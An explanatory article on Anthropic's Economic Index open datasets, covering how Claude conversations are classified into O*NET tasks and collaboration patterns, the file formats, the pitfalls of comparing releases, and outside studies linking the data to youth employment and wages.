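# The Anthropic Economic Index open datasets and their use by outside researchers

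## What has Anthropic released, and how is it made from Claude conversations?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and open datasets on how people use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic published the first release on February 10, 2025 and the sixth on June 26, 2026. Each release is a dated folder of tables on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The tables give counts and percentages that show what share of Claude use goes to each work task, how users split that work with the model and, since September 2025, how use differs between countries and US states.

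Economists had little data of this kind before. Most studies of AI and jobs started from a judgment about what the technology could do. Frey and Osborne (2017) trained a classifier on 70 occupations and used it to predict which others computers could take over. Webb (2019) looked for overlap in wording between patents and job descriptions, and Eloundou and colleagues (2023) used language models to rate individual tasks. Such ratings measure theoretical exposure, which is whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, regardless of whether anyone uses one for it.

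Surveys ask about use only at intervals and rely on what respondents report. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the Anthropic paper behind the first release, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) argued that neither approach could follow real use as the models changed. Their data gave the argument some support, since Claude conversations showed less use in healthcare and more in science than Eloundou and colleagues had expected. The paper also compares a forecast that 80% of US workers could see a tenth of their tasks affected with a finding that about 57% of occupations showed use in a tenth of theirs. This comparison is weaker because one figure counts workers and the other counts occupations, which differ enormously in size.

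### Tasks and occupations

The categories in the tables come from the US government. O*NET, a Department of Labor database, describes the work of each occupation in short task statements, nearly 20,000 in all. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) gives each occupation a code that also shows the broader groups it belongs to. The code for marketing managers is 11-2021, and the 11 stands for the major group Management Occupations. Their O*NET tasks include analyzing market research, developing strategy, consulting on product specifications and coordinating trade shows. Handa and colleagues found Claude being used for the first two but not the last two. Half of the occupation's tasks appeared in their data.

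A conversation counts toward an occupation based on its content, regardless of the user's job. A café owner who plans a promotion with Claude adds to the figures for marketing managers, and someone who plans their own meals adds to the figures for dietitians.

### From a conversation to a count

Handa and colleagues describe the method for the first release, and later releases broadly follow it. To study tasks and collaboration patterns, they drew one million conversations that Free and Pro users had on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from December 16 to 23, 2024. They excluded business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who used Claude through the API, which lets software send requests to the model.

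A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first screened each conversation by answering yes or no to whether it possibly involved an occupational task. The word "possibly" made the screen broad. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's societal impacts team, described the sample as only conversations that were actually about work. But Handa and colleagues' own check classed 23% of the screened conversations as non-work, and between 5 and 10% as coursework. They kept these conversations because most still matched a task that somebody does for pay.

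Handa and colleagues next matched each conversation to an O*NET task. The full list is too long for the model to process at once, so they first organized it into a tree. They converted each task statement into 768 numbers that represent its meaning and grouped statements with similar meanings, about 40 to a group. Claude then proposed broader tasks for each group, merged duplicates and assigned each statement to the broader task that fit best. The tree has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O*NET tasks at the bottom.

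Claude sorts each conversation by choosing the best of the 12 top branches of this tree, then the best branch below that, then a single O*NET task. The numbers are used only to build the tree, and Claude does not use similarity scores to place conversations. If it chooses the wrong branch near the top, it cannot correct the error further down. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, but the results were similar, so they kept the simpler rule. In a separate pass, Claude labels how the user and the model shared the work.

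All of this runs inside Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), a system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Clio* (2024). It lets the company study millions of conversations without staff reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, lists Clio's layers of protection. First, a model extracts an attribute of each chat, such as the user's request, under instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then clusters similar chats and discards clusters with few chats or users. Finally, a second model grades each cluster summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

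The O*NET tables use tasks instead of clusters. Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, to protect users and reduce statistical noise. A task missing from the first release may therefore still have appeared in some conversations.

What remains is to turn task counts into occupation counts. O*NET lists some tasks under several occupations, and Handa and colleagues divided the conversations on such a task equally among them:

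*occupation's count = sum, over its tasks, of (conversations on the task ÷ number of occupations that share the task)*

If 300 conversations fall under a task that three occupations share, each occupation gets 100, even if one employs far more people than the others.

### Automation and augmentation

The collaboration pattern label describes how the user and model share the work. Anthropic sorts the five patterns into two groups. The examples below are adapted from Handa and colleagues.

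| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the whole task | Put this technical documentation into Markdown |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports back what happened when they tried the result | Fix this Python script; now it gives a different error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines Claude's drafts over several rounds | Draft a marketing strategy; now add concrete metrics |
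| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for a check of their own work | Is the logic of my SQL query right? |

When a conversation mixes patterns, Claude picks the most frequent one. It can also answer "None", and Anthropic instructs it to do so liberally. In the first release, Claude classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Handa and colleagues suspected that the true share of augmentation was higher, because users may rework Claude's answers after leaving the chat window, where Anthropic cannot see the changes.

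The distinction between feedback loop and task iteration matters most because it also separates automation from augmentation. Handa and colleagues based this distinction on where the feedback comes from. A conversation is a feedback loop if the user passes on an error message, and task iteration if the revisions are the user's own. However, Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrated a feedback loop with a user who has an email edited and then asks for it to be more casual, which would be task iteration under the 2025 wording. The example alone does not show whether the classifier's instructions also changed.

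### How good are the labels?

Handa and colleagues checked task labels by hand on 150 conversations and pattern labels on 150. They used conversations that users had sent feedback on, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets its researchers read those. The checkers found the task label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of O*NET tasks. They judged the pattern label the best available in 90.7% of cases.

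These scores are decent, but the test was small. With 150 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure behind the 86% could be from about 80% to 91%. The checkers were also judging a label Claude had already chosen, which is easier than picking one of 19,530 tasks without seeing Claude's choice.

A second test in the same paper gave weaker results. Handa and colleagues used Clio to cluster about 2.8 million conversations from November 28 to December 18, 2024 by what the user wanted, assigned whole clusters to O*NET tasks, and compared the results with those from labeling conversations individually. The two methods agreed closely on broad occupational categories, where the Pearson correlation never fell below 0.95. It fell as low as 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, fell to 0.58 for occupations and 0.22 for tasks. The two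 samples differed in dates and screening, so not all of the disagreement comes from the labeling. Handa and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to O*NET itself, which contains near-duplicates such as two separate statements about tracing faults in computer systems. Whatever the cause, the shares for major occupational groups are much more reliable than the share for any one task.

The model used to classify the conversations also affects the results, though less. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found 49% automation in the August 2025 conversations when Claude Sonnet 4 labeled them, and 45% when the older Sonnet 3.7 did.

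Anthropic (2026) set a lower standard for the measures it added in January 2026, claiming only "directional accuracy" for them. A task with a higher score for years of education is probably more complex, but readers should not take the number of years literally. Anthropic's researchers compared candidate classifiers with a human's ratings on a small set of feedback conversations, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They revised or dropped the classifiers that performed poorly and ended up with nine. For task success, a simple question agreed better with the human ratings than an elaborate one. As an outside check, the researchers found that the education score rises with the share of workers in an occupation who hold a bachelor's degree.

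### The releases

The first-party API is Anthropic's own channel for developers and firms, so the sample excludes requests that reach Claude through other companies' services. Each API record in the January 2026 release is a single request with its response, even if it came from the middle of a longer exchange, because nothing in the data links one request to the next. Cowork, added in June 2026, is a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks with little supervision.

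| Released | Sampling window | Channels | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2025 | December 16–23, 2024 (tasks and patterns) | Claude.ai, Free and Pro | O*NET task shares; automation and augmentation |
| March 27, 2025 | February and March 2025 | Claude.ai | Patterns for each task; use of extended thinking; clusters of similar requests |
| September 15, 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | Claude.ai, first-party API | API data; more than 150 countries and all US states (Claude.ai only) |
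| January 15, 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro and Max), first-party API | Task complexity, skill, autonomy, success and purpose |
| March 2026, separate tables | Built from Index data | See the releases above | Occupation and task scores for the labor market |
| March 24, 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai, first-party API | New window; report on experienced users and choice of model |
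| June 26, 2026 | April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork together, first-party API | Monthly data; more than 30 types of output |

The samples for January and for the March report (Anthropic, 2026) each contained a million records from Claude.ai and a million from the API. In June, Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with daily samples of conversations. This allowed hourly use to be tracked in the report, although the published tables are monthly. The output types record what a conversation produced, such as an explanation, a document or code.

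The separate tables belong to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They contain a score for each task, called task penetration, and a score for each occupation, called observed exposure. Anthropic builds observed exposure from the task scores to measure how much of a job's work is both feasible for a language model and visible in work-related Claude use. To produce these scores, Anthropic combined its usage data with ratings of what models could do and O*NET's task lists for around 800 occupations.

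At the launch, Anthropic planned a new edition every six months. Releases have since come faster, from six weeks to under six months apart. Anthropic had not published a seventh release by mid-November 2026, when its Index page still listed its last update as June 26. In July, Anthropic (2026) added a connector that lets people query the existing data inside Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on November 23, is a separate study based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude.

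### License, credit and what Anthropic withholds

Anthropic (2025) puts the data under CC-BY and the code under the MIT License in the repository's README. The metadata at the top of that README carries only an MIT tag, as did Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* README for the first release. A researcher who looks only at the tag will get the wrong license for the data. This does little practical harm, since both licenses let anyone copy, change and republish the material, including for profit.

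CC-BY requires users to credit Anthropic, link to the license and note any changes. The MIT License requires them to keep its copyright and permission notice with copies of the code. Anthropic also supplies ready-made citations for its reports. Coverdale (2026) gives an example of credit in *aieconindex*, a package for loading the data into the statistics program R. The credit names Anthropic and CC-BY and adds that Anthropic has not endorsed the product. The package's CRAN page lists the license as CC-BY 4.0, but Anthropic's own license statement doesn't give a version number.

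Anthropic cannot relicense the data it took from other sources. O*NET has its own CC BY 4.0 license, which requires credit to the Department of Labor. The wage figures in Handa and colleagues' paper come from a third party's scrape of the O*NET website, and their reference list marks that scrape as non-commercial. Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index* copy of the documentation shows that the September 2025 release includes per-capita measures, which rely on outside population figures. Anyone who builds a commercial product should check the license terms for each of these columns.

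Anthropic publishes the tables behind the report but withholds the conversations, all records of individual users and the internal pipeline that runs the classification. Axios's 2025 report that the company was publishing all its data is therefore true of the tables but not of the underlying data. Anthropic also publishes the classifier prompts, and the March 2025 folder of its *EconomicIndex* (2025) includes a notebook for reproducing that month's report analysis. Outsiders can reanalyze the counts, but they cannot relabel a conversation, sort the raw text by another scheme or lower the 15-conversation minimum.

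Outside researchers also cannot reproduce some of Anthropic's own findings, because the calculations require records of individual conversations, which only Anthropic has. For example, Anthropic found in its March 2026 report that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when it compared users on the same narrow task.

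## What do the files contain, and can one release be compared with another?

Since September 2025, the main usage files have come in a long format. Each row holds a single value, and nine other columns identify it. This row is from the March 2026 release:

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `geo_id` | AE | United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| `geography` | country | The place is a country, not a region or the world |
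| `date_start` | 2026-02-05 | Start of the sample |
| `date_end` | 2026-02-12 | End of the sample |
| `platform_and_product` | Claude AI (Free, Pro, and Max) | Claude.ai users on these three plans |
| `facet` | collaboration | The dimension: how user and model shared the work |
| `level` | 0 | Position in a hierarchy, which matters only for grouped requests |
| `variable` | collaboration_pct | The metric: a percentage of the place's conversations |
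| `cluster_name` | directive | The category within the dimension |
| `value` | 32.589286 | The number itself |

About 32.6% of the sampled Claude.ai conversations from the UAE that week were directive, meaning the user handed over the whole task. A separate row gives the count, 1,533 of 4,704 conversations. The six decimal places overstate the precision, since sampling error alone is about 1.3 percentage points either way.

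Each facet divides the same conversations differently, so adding counts across facets counts conversations more than once. The `request` facet also groups similar requests at three levels, from narrow clusters (0) to broad ones (2), so adding counts across its levels causes the same problem. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release calls these "complexity levels" in one place, but they don't indicate how hard the requests are.

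Some facets hold estimates instead of categories, such as how long a person would need for the task without AI. For these, the files give means, medians, 95% confidence intervals and histograms. The intervals account for sampling error but not for the chance that Claude misjudged the time. The API file also gives the cost and length of requests, but only relative to an average of 1.0, so a reader can see that a task costs twice the average but not how many dollars it costs.

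### Percentages within a task

Crossed facets combine two dimensions. In `onet_task::collaboration`, each row gives the share of one task's conversations that follow one collaboration pattern, and the percentages sum to 100 within each task. To get a share of all use, multiply by the task's own share:

*share of all use = task's share of all use × pattern's share within the task*

Suppose a sample has 10,000 conversations, with 200 on translation and 1,000 on debugging. If 80% of the translation conversations are directive, they make up 2% × 80% = 1.6% of all use. If 30% of the debugging conversations are directive, they make up 10% × 30% = 3%. Debugging contributes more directive use despite its lower percentage. The directive share of the two tasks together is 460 out of 1,200, or about 38%, whereas averaging the two percentages would give 55%.

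The automation share also depends on the denominator. In the UAE, 1,533 directive and 438 feedback-loop conversations make 1,971 automated ones, or 41.9% of the total. But Claude labeled 145 of the UAE's conversations "none", meaning that no collaboration pattern applied. Anthropic excludes these when it calculates automation shares, which gives 1,971 out of 4,559, or 43.2%. Researchers need to exclude them too before comparing a share from the raw file with one that Anthropic published.

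### Use relative to population

Large countries account for more conversations simply because more people live there. To adjust for this, Appel and colleagues introduced a usage index:

*usage index = place's share of Claude use ÷ place's share of working-age population*

A value of 1 means a place uses Claude as much as its population would predict. The UAE had 0.4704% of the sampled use in February 2026. If it had 0.2% of the world's working-age population, an illustrative figure, its index would be 0.4704 ÷ 0.2, or about 2.4. For US states, both shares are relative to the United States instead of the world.

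Baselight's copy of the September 2025 documentation defines working age as 15 to 64 and lists the population sources. Anyone recalculating the index must also include the same countries in the population total as Anthropic did. Leaving out a populous country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as China, raises the population shares of all other countries and so lowers their index values.

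The index counts conversations, not people, so a small group of heavy users can raise it. The September release also sorts places into usage tiers, with 0 for little or no use and 1 to 4 for quartiles of the rest. Because quartiles are relative, a country can drop a tier even if its residents use Claude more than before.

### Small places and missing categories

Anthropic set minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state, and in January 2026 it extended the 100-conversation minimum to regions worldwide. It applies these minimums only to the "enriched" files, which add measures such as the usage index. The raw files still include places with fewer conversations.

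Andorra has only 74 conversations in the raw March 2026 file. Claude judged 53 of them successful, a rate of 72%, but with so few conversations the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. Ranking countries straight from the raw file will put places with this little data at the top and bottom.

The file also lists no feedback-loop or validation conversations for Andorra. It lists 15 directive, 20 learning and 23 task iteration conversations, plus 16 under `not_classified`, which covers conversations that Claude could not classify and those that Anthropic withheld for privacy. The missing patterns are probably among those 16, so their absence does not mean a count of zero. The label "none", by contrast, is an actual classification, for example that no O*NET task fits.

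Privacy filtering also makes small countries look less varied. The smallest published task count for the UAE is 15, which was the minimum in the first release. If that minimum still applies, a task must make up about 0.3% of the UAE's conversations to be listed, but only 0.0015% of the million conversations worldwide. The number of tasks listed for a country therefore depends partly on its sample size, and is a poor measure of how many kinds of work people there do with Claude.

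Every row of the API data covers the whole world, with no geographic breakdown. Anthropic's documentation does not give a reason, but a likely one is that Anthropic locates Claude.ai users by IP address, while API requests come from a company's servers, which may be in a different country from the people using its product.

### From task penetration to observed exposure

The two labor market tables, `task_penetration` and `job_exposure`, are much simpler. *AI Economic Pulse*, an independent dashboard built on the data, lists them at 1.9 megabytes and 37 kilobytes, compared with 96 megabytes for a Claude.ai usage file.

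Anthropic counts a task as covered only if it has a theoretical exposure rating of at least 0.5 and at least 100 observations of work-related use in Claude's records. Eloundou and colleagues rated a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

A task that fails either test scores zero. For the rest, automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half weight, which gives:

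*task penetration = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of use*

The score therefore runs from 0.5 to 1. Use through the API also pushes it up. Ratings of 0.5 and 1 have the same effect once a task has passed the test. To get observed exposure, Anthropic averages the task scores, weighted by how much of the job's time each task takes. Here is a made-up occupation with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Work-related observations | Automated share | Task penetration | Contribution |
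|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reports | 40% | 1 | 500 | 60% | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Analyze records | 25% | 0.5 | 150 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Answer queries | 20% | 1 | 80 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect sites | 15% | 0 | 300 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | | 0.47 |

The occupation's observed exposure is 47%. If answering queries had 20 more observations and the same automated share, it would score 0.75 and add 0.15, raising the occupation's exposure to 62%. A small change in the data can therefore greatly change the observed exposure of a job with only a few important tasks.

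An occupation can score zero even if some people use Claude for it. Anthropic found that 30% of US workers were in occupations with zero exposure, including cooks and lifeguards, because their tasks appeared too rarely to pass the minimum. Computer programmers scored 75%, but that is not the share of their work that Claude does. An occupation would get the same score if people used Claude for all of its tasks and half of that use was automated.

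Anthropic made several judgment calls in calculating the scores, including the half weight and the minimum. It reports that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternatives. This supports using the scores to sort occupations into more and less exposed, as Anthropic does, but it is weaker evidence that a small difference, such as 47% versus 52%, is meaningful.

If Anthropic updated the scores from a larger sample, more tasks would reach the minimum of 100 observations, and exposure would rise even if nobody had changed how they used Claude. The current scores combine data from August and November 2025 into a single snapshot, so they cannot show a trend.

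### Matching the tables across releases

Some differences between releases are inconvenient but do not affect what the numbers mean. The first release had separate files for task shares and for automation and augmentation. The March 2025 tables were also wide, with different measures in separate columns. A researcher can reshape these into the long format without losing information.

A filter written for one release may find no rows in the next, because codes, column names and labels change. In the raw September 2025 file, countries and US states both have two-letter codes, so only the `geography` column distinguishes Canada from California, which are both CA. In the raw January 2026 file, California became US-CA, and the label for its geographic level changed from `state_us` to `country-state` as Anthropic added regions in other countries. Anthropic then renamed the `geography` column to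 `geo_level` in the June 2026 files. The product label also changed, from "Claude AI (Free and Pro)" in the January documentation to "Claude AI (Free, Pro, and Max)" in the March file.

Linking tasks to occupations is harder. The usage files identify O*NET tasks by their wording, in lower case, not by ID number. According to the September 2025 documentation, that wording comes from O*NET version 20.1 (2015), but the occupational structure is from 2019. Computer programmers have the code 15-1131 in the older system and 15-1251 in the newer one. Merging the tables by code alone can therefore drop computer programmers, the most exposed occupation in Anthropic's data, without any error message. Newer O*NET versions have also reworded or dropped some tasks.

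The safest approach is to match the tasks to version 20.1 and then use an official table to convert old occupation codes to new ones. When several occupations share a task, researchers also have to divide its conversations among them, or the merge will count each conversation several times. The major occupational groups are easier to match because the first two digits of the code have stayed largely the same.

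### Changes in what the numbers measure

Even perfectly matched tables can differ for reasons unrelated to how people work. The simplest mistake is to treat a change in counts as a change in use. The January and March 2026 releases each use a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations, regardless of how many took place. If a country's share fell from 1% to 0.9% while total use doubled, its count in the sample would fall by 10% even though its use had risen by 80%.

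The dates of the sample matter too, because a single week can be unusual. The first sample came from just before Christmas. In the daily samples for its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related requests on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Monthly data reduce such spikes but do not remove them, so April 2026 will still show more tax work than May.

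Months also differ in their number of weekend days. The personal share of chat and Cowork conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. April 2026 had eight weekend days out of 30, and May had ten out of 31. If each day carried equal weight, the extra weekend days alone would raise the personal share by almost a percentage point from April to May. The older samples avoid this problem because each covers one week, which always has two weekend days.

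Changes in product coverage are more serious. The June release combines ordinary chats with Cowork, which no earlier release included. A rise in automation between February and April could therefore come from adding Cowork, even if people chat the same way as before.

Anthropic's comparison of chat and Cowork with Claude Code, its coding agent, suggests how much the product a person uses can change the measured pattern, even when the work is the same. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap remained when Anthropic compared the same kinds of tasks. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt.

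New Claude models affect the data in two ways, because they both answer users and label the conversations. A more capable model may lead people to hand over more of their work, but a new classifier may change the labels even when use stays the same. When Appel and colleagues labeled the August 2025 conversations with two different models, the automation share differed by four percentage points. Directive conversations rose from 27% in the first release to 39% in August 2025, and a classifier effect of about that size could explain only part of the increase, though it could easily explain a change of two or three points. Statistical significance is little help in telling real changes from classifier effects, because with a million conversations even a change of a fifth of a point is significant.

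### Which comparisons are sound?

Comparisons within one release and one channel are the safest, because the sampling dates, products and classifiers are the same. A researcher can compare major occupational groups, or countries well above the 200-conversation minimum, with reasonable confidence. Comparing chat figures with API figures requires more caution, even within a release, because a chat record is a whole conversation and an API record is a single request.

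The January and March 2026 releases are the closest match. Each covers a million Claude.ai conversations from one week and has 34 facets. However, the product label in the March file adds the Max plan, and the models changed between the two samples. Anthropic took the January release's sample just before it launched Claude Opus 4.5, and the sample in the March report by Anthropic (2026) coincided with the launch of Opus 4.6. The two months in the June release can also be compared with each other if the researcher allows for weekends and deadlines.

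Over longer periods, researchers can trust large changes in broad groups much more than small ones, and rankings more than exact levels. Individual tasks are the weakest basis for a trend because a small change in labeling can move conversations between O*NET's near-duplicate tasks. Combining these tasks before comparing releases removes much of this noise. A trend line for automation across all six releases would mix changes in use with changes in products, sampling and labeling.

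### Can a newcomer reproduce the figures?

The documentation explains individual columns well enough for a newcomer to interpret any row and turn crossed percentages into overall shares. For September 2025, it also names the notebook that calculates the usage index and gives download dates for the outside data, which is enough to rebuild the index.

The January 2026 documentation is less complete. It describes country codes and minimums for an enriched file, but lists only raw files as sources and no longer lists the population data. At one point, Anthropic's README for the repository also gave the wrong folder for January's API file, September 2025. These problems are small for an experienced programmer, but they may stop a beginner. A bigger problem is that Anthropic provides no table showing which measures are comparable across releases, so each researcher has to work this out from six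 sets of files and reports.

Coverdale's R package, *aieconindex*, can list releases, download tables, retrieve task statements and compare releases, according to its manual, *Access the 'Anthropic Economic Index' Dataset*. The package handles the change from wide to long tables and recognizes the new monthly files. Its comparison function matches the rows that two releases share and calculates the difference. The function leaves out tasks that appear in only one release and, for monthly releases, uses only the latest month. Its result does not show whether a difference comes from users or from a new classifier.

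The connector that Anthropic launched in July 2026 requires no programming. One of Anthropic's suggested questions is which tasks people are automating and how that has changed over the past year. It is fairly easy to tell from one release which tasks people are automating, but measuring the change runs into every problem with comparing releases, and a fluent answer can easily hide those problems. Anthropic says Claude will point users to the data's limitations, and users can ask to see the underlying figures. Users who ask about change also need to know which releases, products and sampling dates the answer compares.

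## What have outside researchers found with the data?

Anthropic's tables contain no employment or wage records, so economists studying jobs have to join them to other data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) joined the tables to records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations with the highest automation shares in Claude use, but not in those with the highest augmentation shares.

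### How the payroll study works

The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, from January 2021 to September 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept full-time workers under 70 with a recorded job title, at firms with earnings records for every month. ADP had matched more than 7,000 job titles to occupation codes. The researchers converted these to the 2018 codes and added Eloundou and colleagues' theoretical exposure ratings and the Economic Index figures for each occupation. The Economic Index figures measure how much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks and how much of that use is automation or augmentation.

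They then sorted occupations into groups by each measure and followed employment from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch. They put occupations with too few conversations in a separate category. For most measures, they divided the remaining occupations into five equal groups, but for automation they could make only four, because more than a fifth of those occupations had an automation share of zero.

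The study's headline number, a 16% relative decline for young workers, does not come from Anthropic's data. It comes from a regression that sorts occupations by theoretical exposure and compares young workers within the same firm in the same month. Suppose a firm employs 100 young people in highly exposed jobs and 100 in the least exposed jobs. If it cuts both groups to 90, the regression finds no effect, because the whole firm shrank. If it cuts the exposed group to 76 and the other to 90, the regression finds a gap of about 16%. (The paper's main text gives the estimate as 15 log points, which converts to a decline of about 14%.)

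The automation result has no such control for what happens across a firm. A later revision added a third figure, 19%, which also lacks it:

| Result for ages 22–25 | Payroll data through | Occupations sorted by | Controls for firm-wide changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% relative decline | September 2025 | Theoretical exposure | Yes |
| 19% shortfall | June 2026 | Theoretical exposure | No |
| Decline where automation shares are high | September 2025, then repeated with newer data | Claude use | No |

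### Automation shares and low Claude use

In this study, the total includes conversations labeled as neither automation nor augmentation, so a low share of one doesn't imply a high share of the other. An occupation with 10% automation, 15% augmentation and 75% unlabeled use would rank low on both.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that occupations at the bottom of the augmentation ranking often have very little Claude use. The average occupation in the two lowest groups had 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.33% to 0.47% in the top three. A low ranking therefore often reflects how little people use Claude for the work, rather than Claude replacing workers.

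A related problem is that the automation groups partly reflect overall Claude use, which rises from an average of 0.05% of conversations in the lowest group to 0.73% in the highest. The results were similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little use. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because use still varies among the remaining occupations.

Anthropic's data have one advantage over the theoretical ratings. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the sample back to 2018, the occupations with the highest theoretical exposure were already growing more slowly from around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The occupations that ranked highest on the Anthropic measures had kept pace with the others until generative AI arrived, so the later gap is less likely to be the continuation of an old trend.

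### What newer data show

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats the comparison on its Canaries Dashboard, which uses data from 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. According to the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the automation and augmentation figures come from Anthropic's March 2026 report. In the dashboard's July 2026 update, young workers' employment still fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations with higher automation shares. Augmentation shares had no clear relationship with employment.

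The automation result held from one release to another, which is reassuring given how much the samples and classifiers had changed. But the dashboard reports a correlation, and its sample excludes firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years.

The timing of the decline fits AI as the cause less well than the first charts suggested. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that, with the firm controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes significant only in 2024. They attributed the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. They doubted that rising interest rates were the main one, because the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

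In their August 2026 revision of the full study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Since November 2022, employment had fallen about 11% in the exposed group and grown about 10% in the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving.

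The revision again found the declines concentrated where Claude use leans toward automation, but it weakened the case for the 16% figure. After improvements to the data pipeline, the estimates with firm controls had the same direction but depended more on how the researchers set up the regression. The gaps also shrank when they accounted for education. The researchers call their results descriptive, and the automation finding is descriptive too.

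Studies of AI adoption at individual firms have produced conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026), who found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. The Danish result is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that firms are replacing juniors with AI, though workers may use AI without encouragement.

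### Why household surveys show less change

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the same question with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Its researchers measured changes in the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. They reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the labor market was broadly stable, whereas large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations.

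According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the tracker's 2026 edition finds little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. In a follow-up, Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) adjusted for underlying differences between exposed occupations and others and found no relationship.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from studying different groups of workers. Stanford's figures show only a modest difference for workers of all ages, with employment growing 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew 2.0% in the least exposed. These young workers made up only 7.4% of the sample in November 2022. If they were spread across occupations like everyone else, about two-thirds of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A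 19% shortfall among those workers would reduce total employment by less than 1%, which a study of total employment could easily miss.

The survey also has too few young workers to track them closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that it covers 44,000 to 51,000 employed people a month. If 7.4% of them are aged 22 to 25, that is about 3,500 people, or 700 in each of five equal exposure groups. The payroll sample has 250,000 to 350,000 workers of that age. The survey's occupation categories are also broader. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) point out in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* that some of them correspond to several O*NET occupations, so a researcher has to combine jobs that may have quite different automation shares.

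Sample size does not fully explain why the payroll and household results differ, because only the household survey represents the whole country. In their August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger gaps in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The discrepancy was concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and was partly due to new weights in a Census Bureau survey. The payroll data are better for detecting a change among young workers, but probably overstate its size nationally.

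More recent survey evidence also gives little cause for alarm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS to compare summer 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking. This does not rule out the Stanford result, since a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take another job.

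Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's data on 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. This is nearly the reverse of the Stanford result, which found an effect on employment but hardly any on base pay.

### Do people use AI for neighboring tasks?

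Other researchers have used the Index to study how AI fits into the sequence of tasks in a job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, start from a model in which a worker can hand several consecutive steps to AI and check only the final output. A data scientist might have AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report. In simplified form:

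*expected time for a chain = time to check the final output ÷ chance that every step succeeds*

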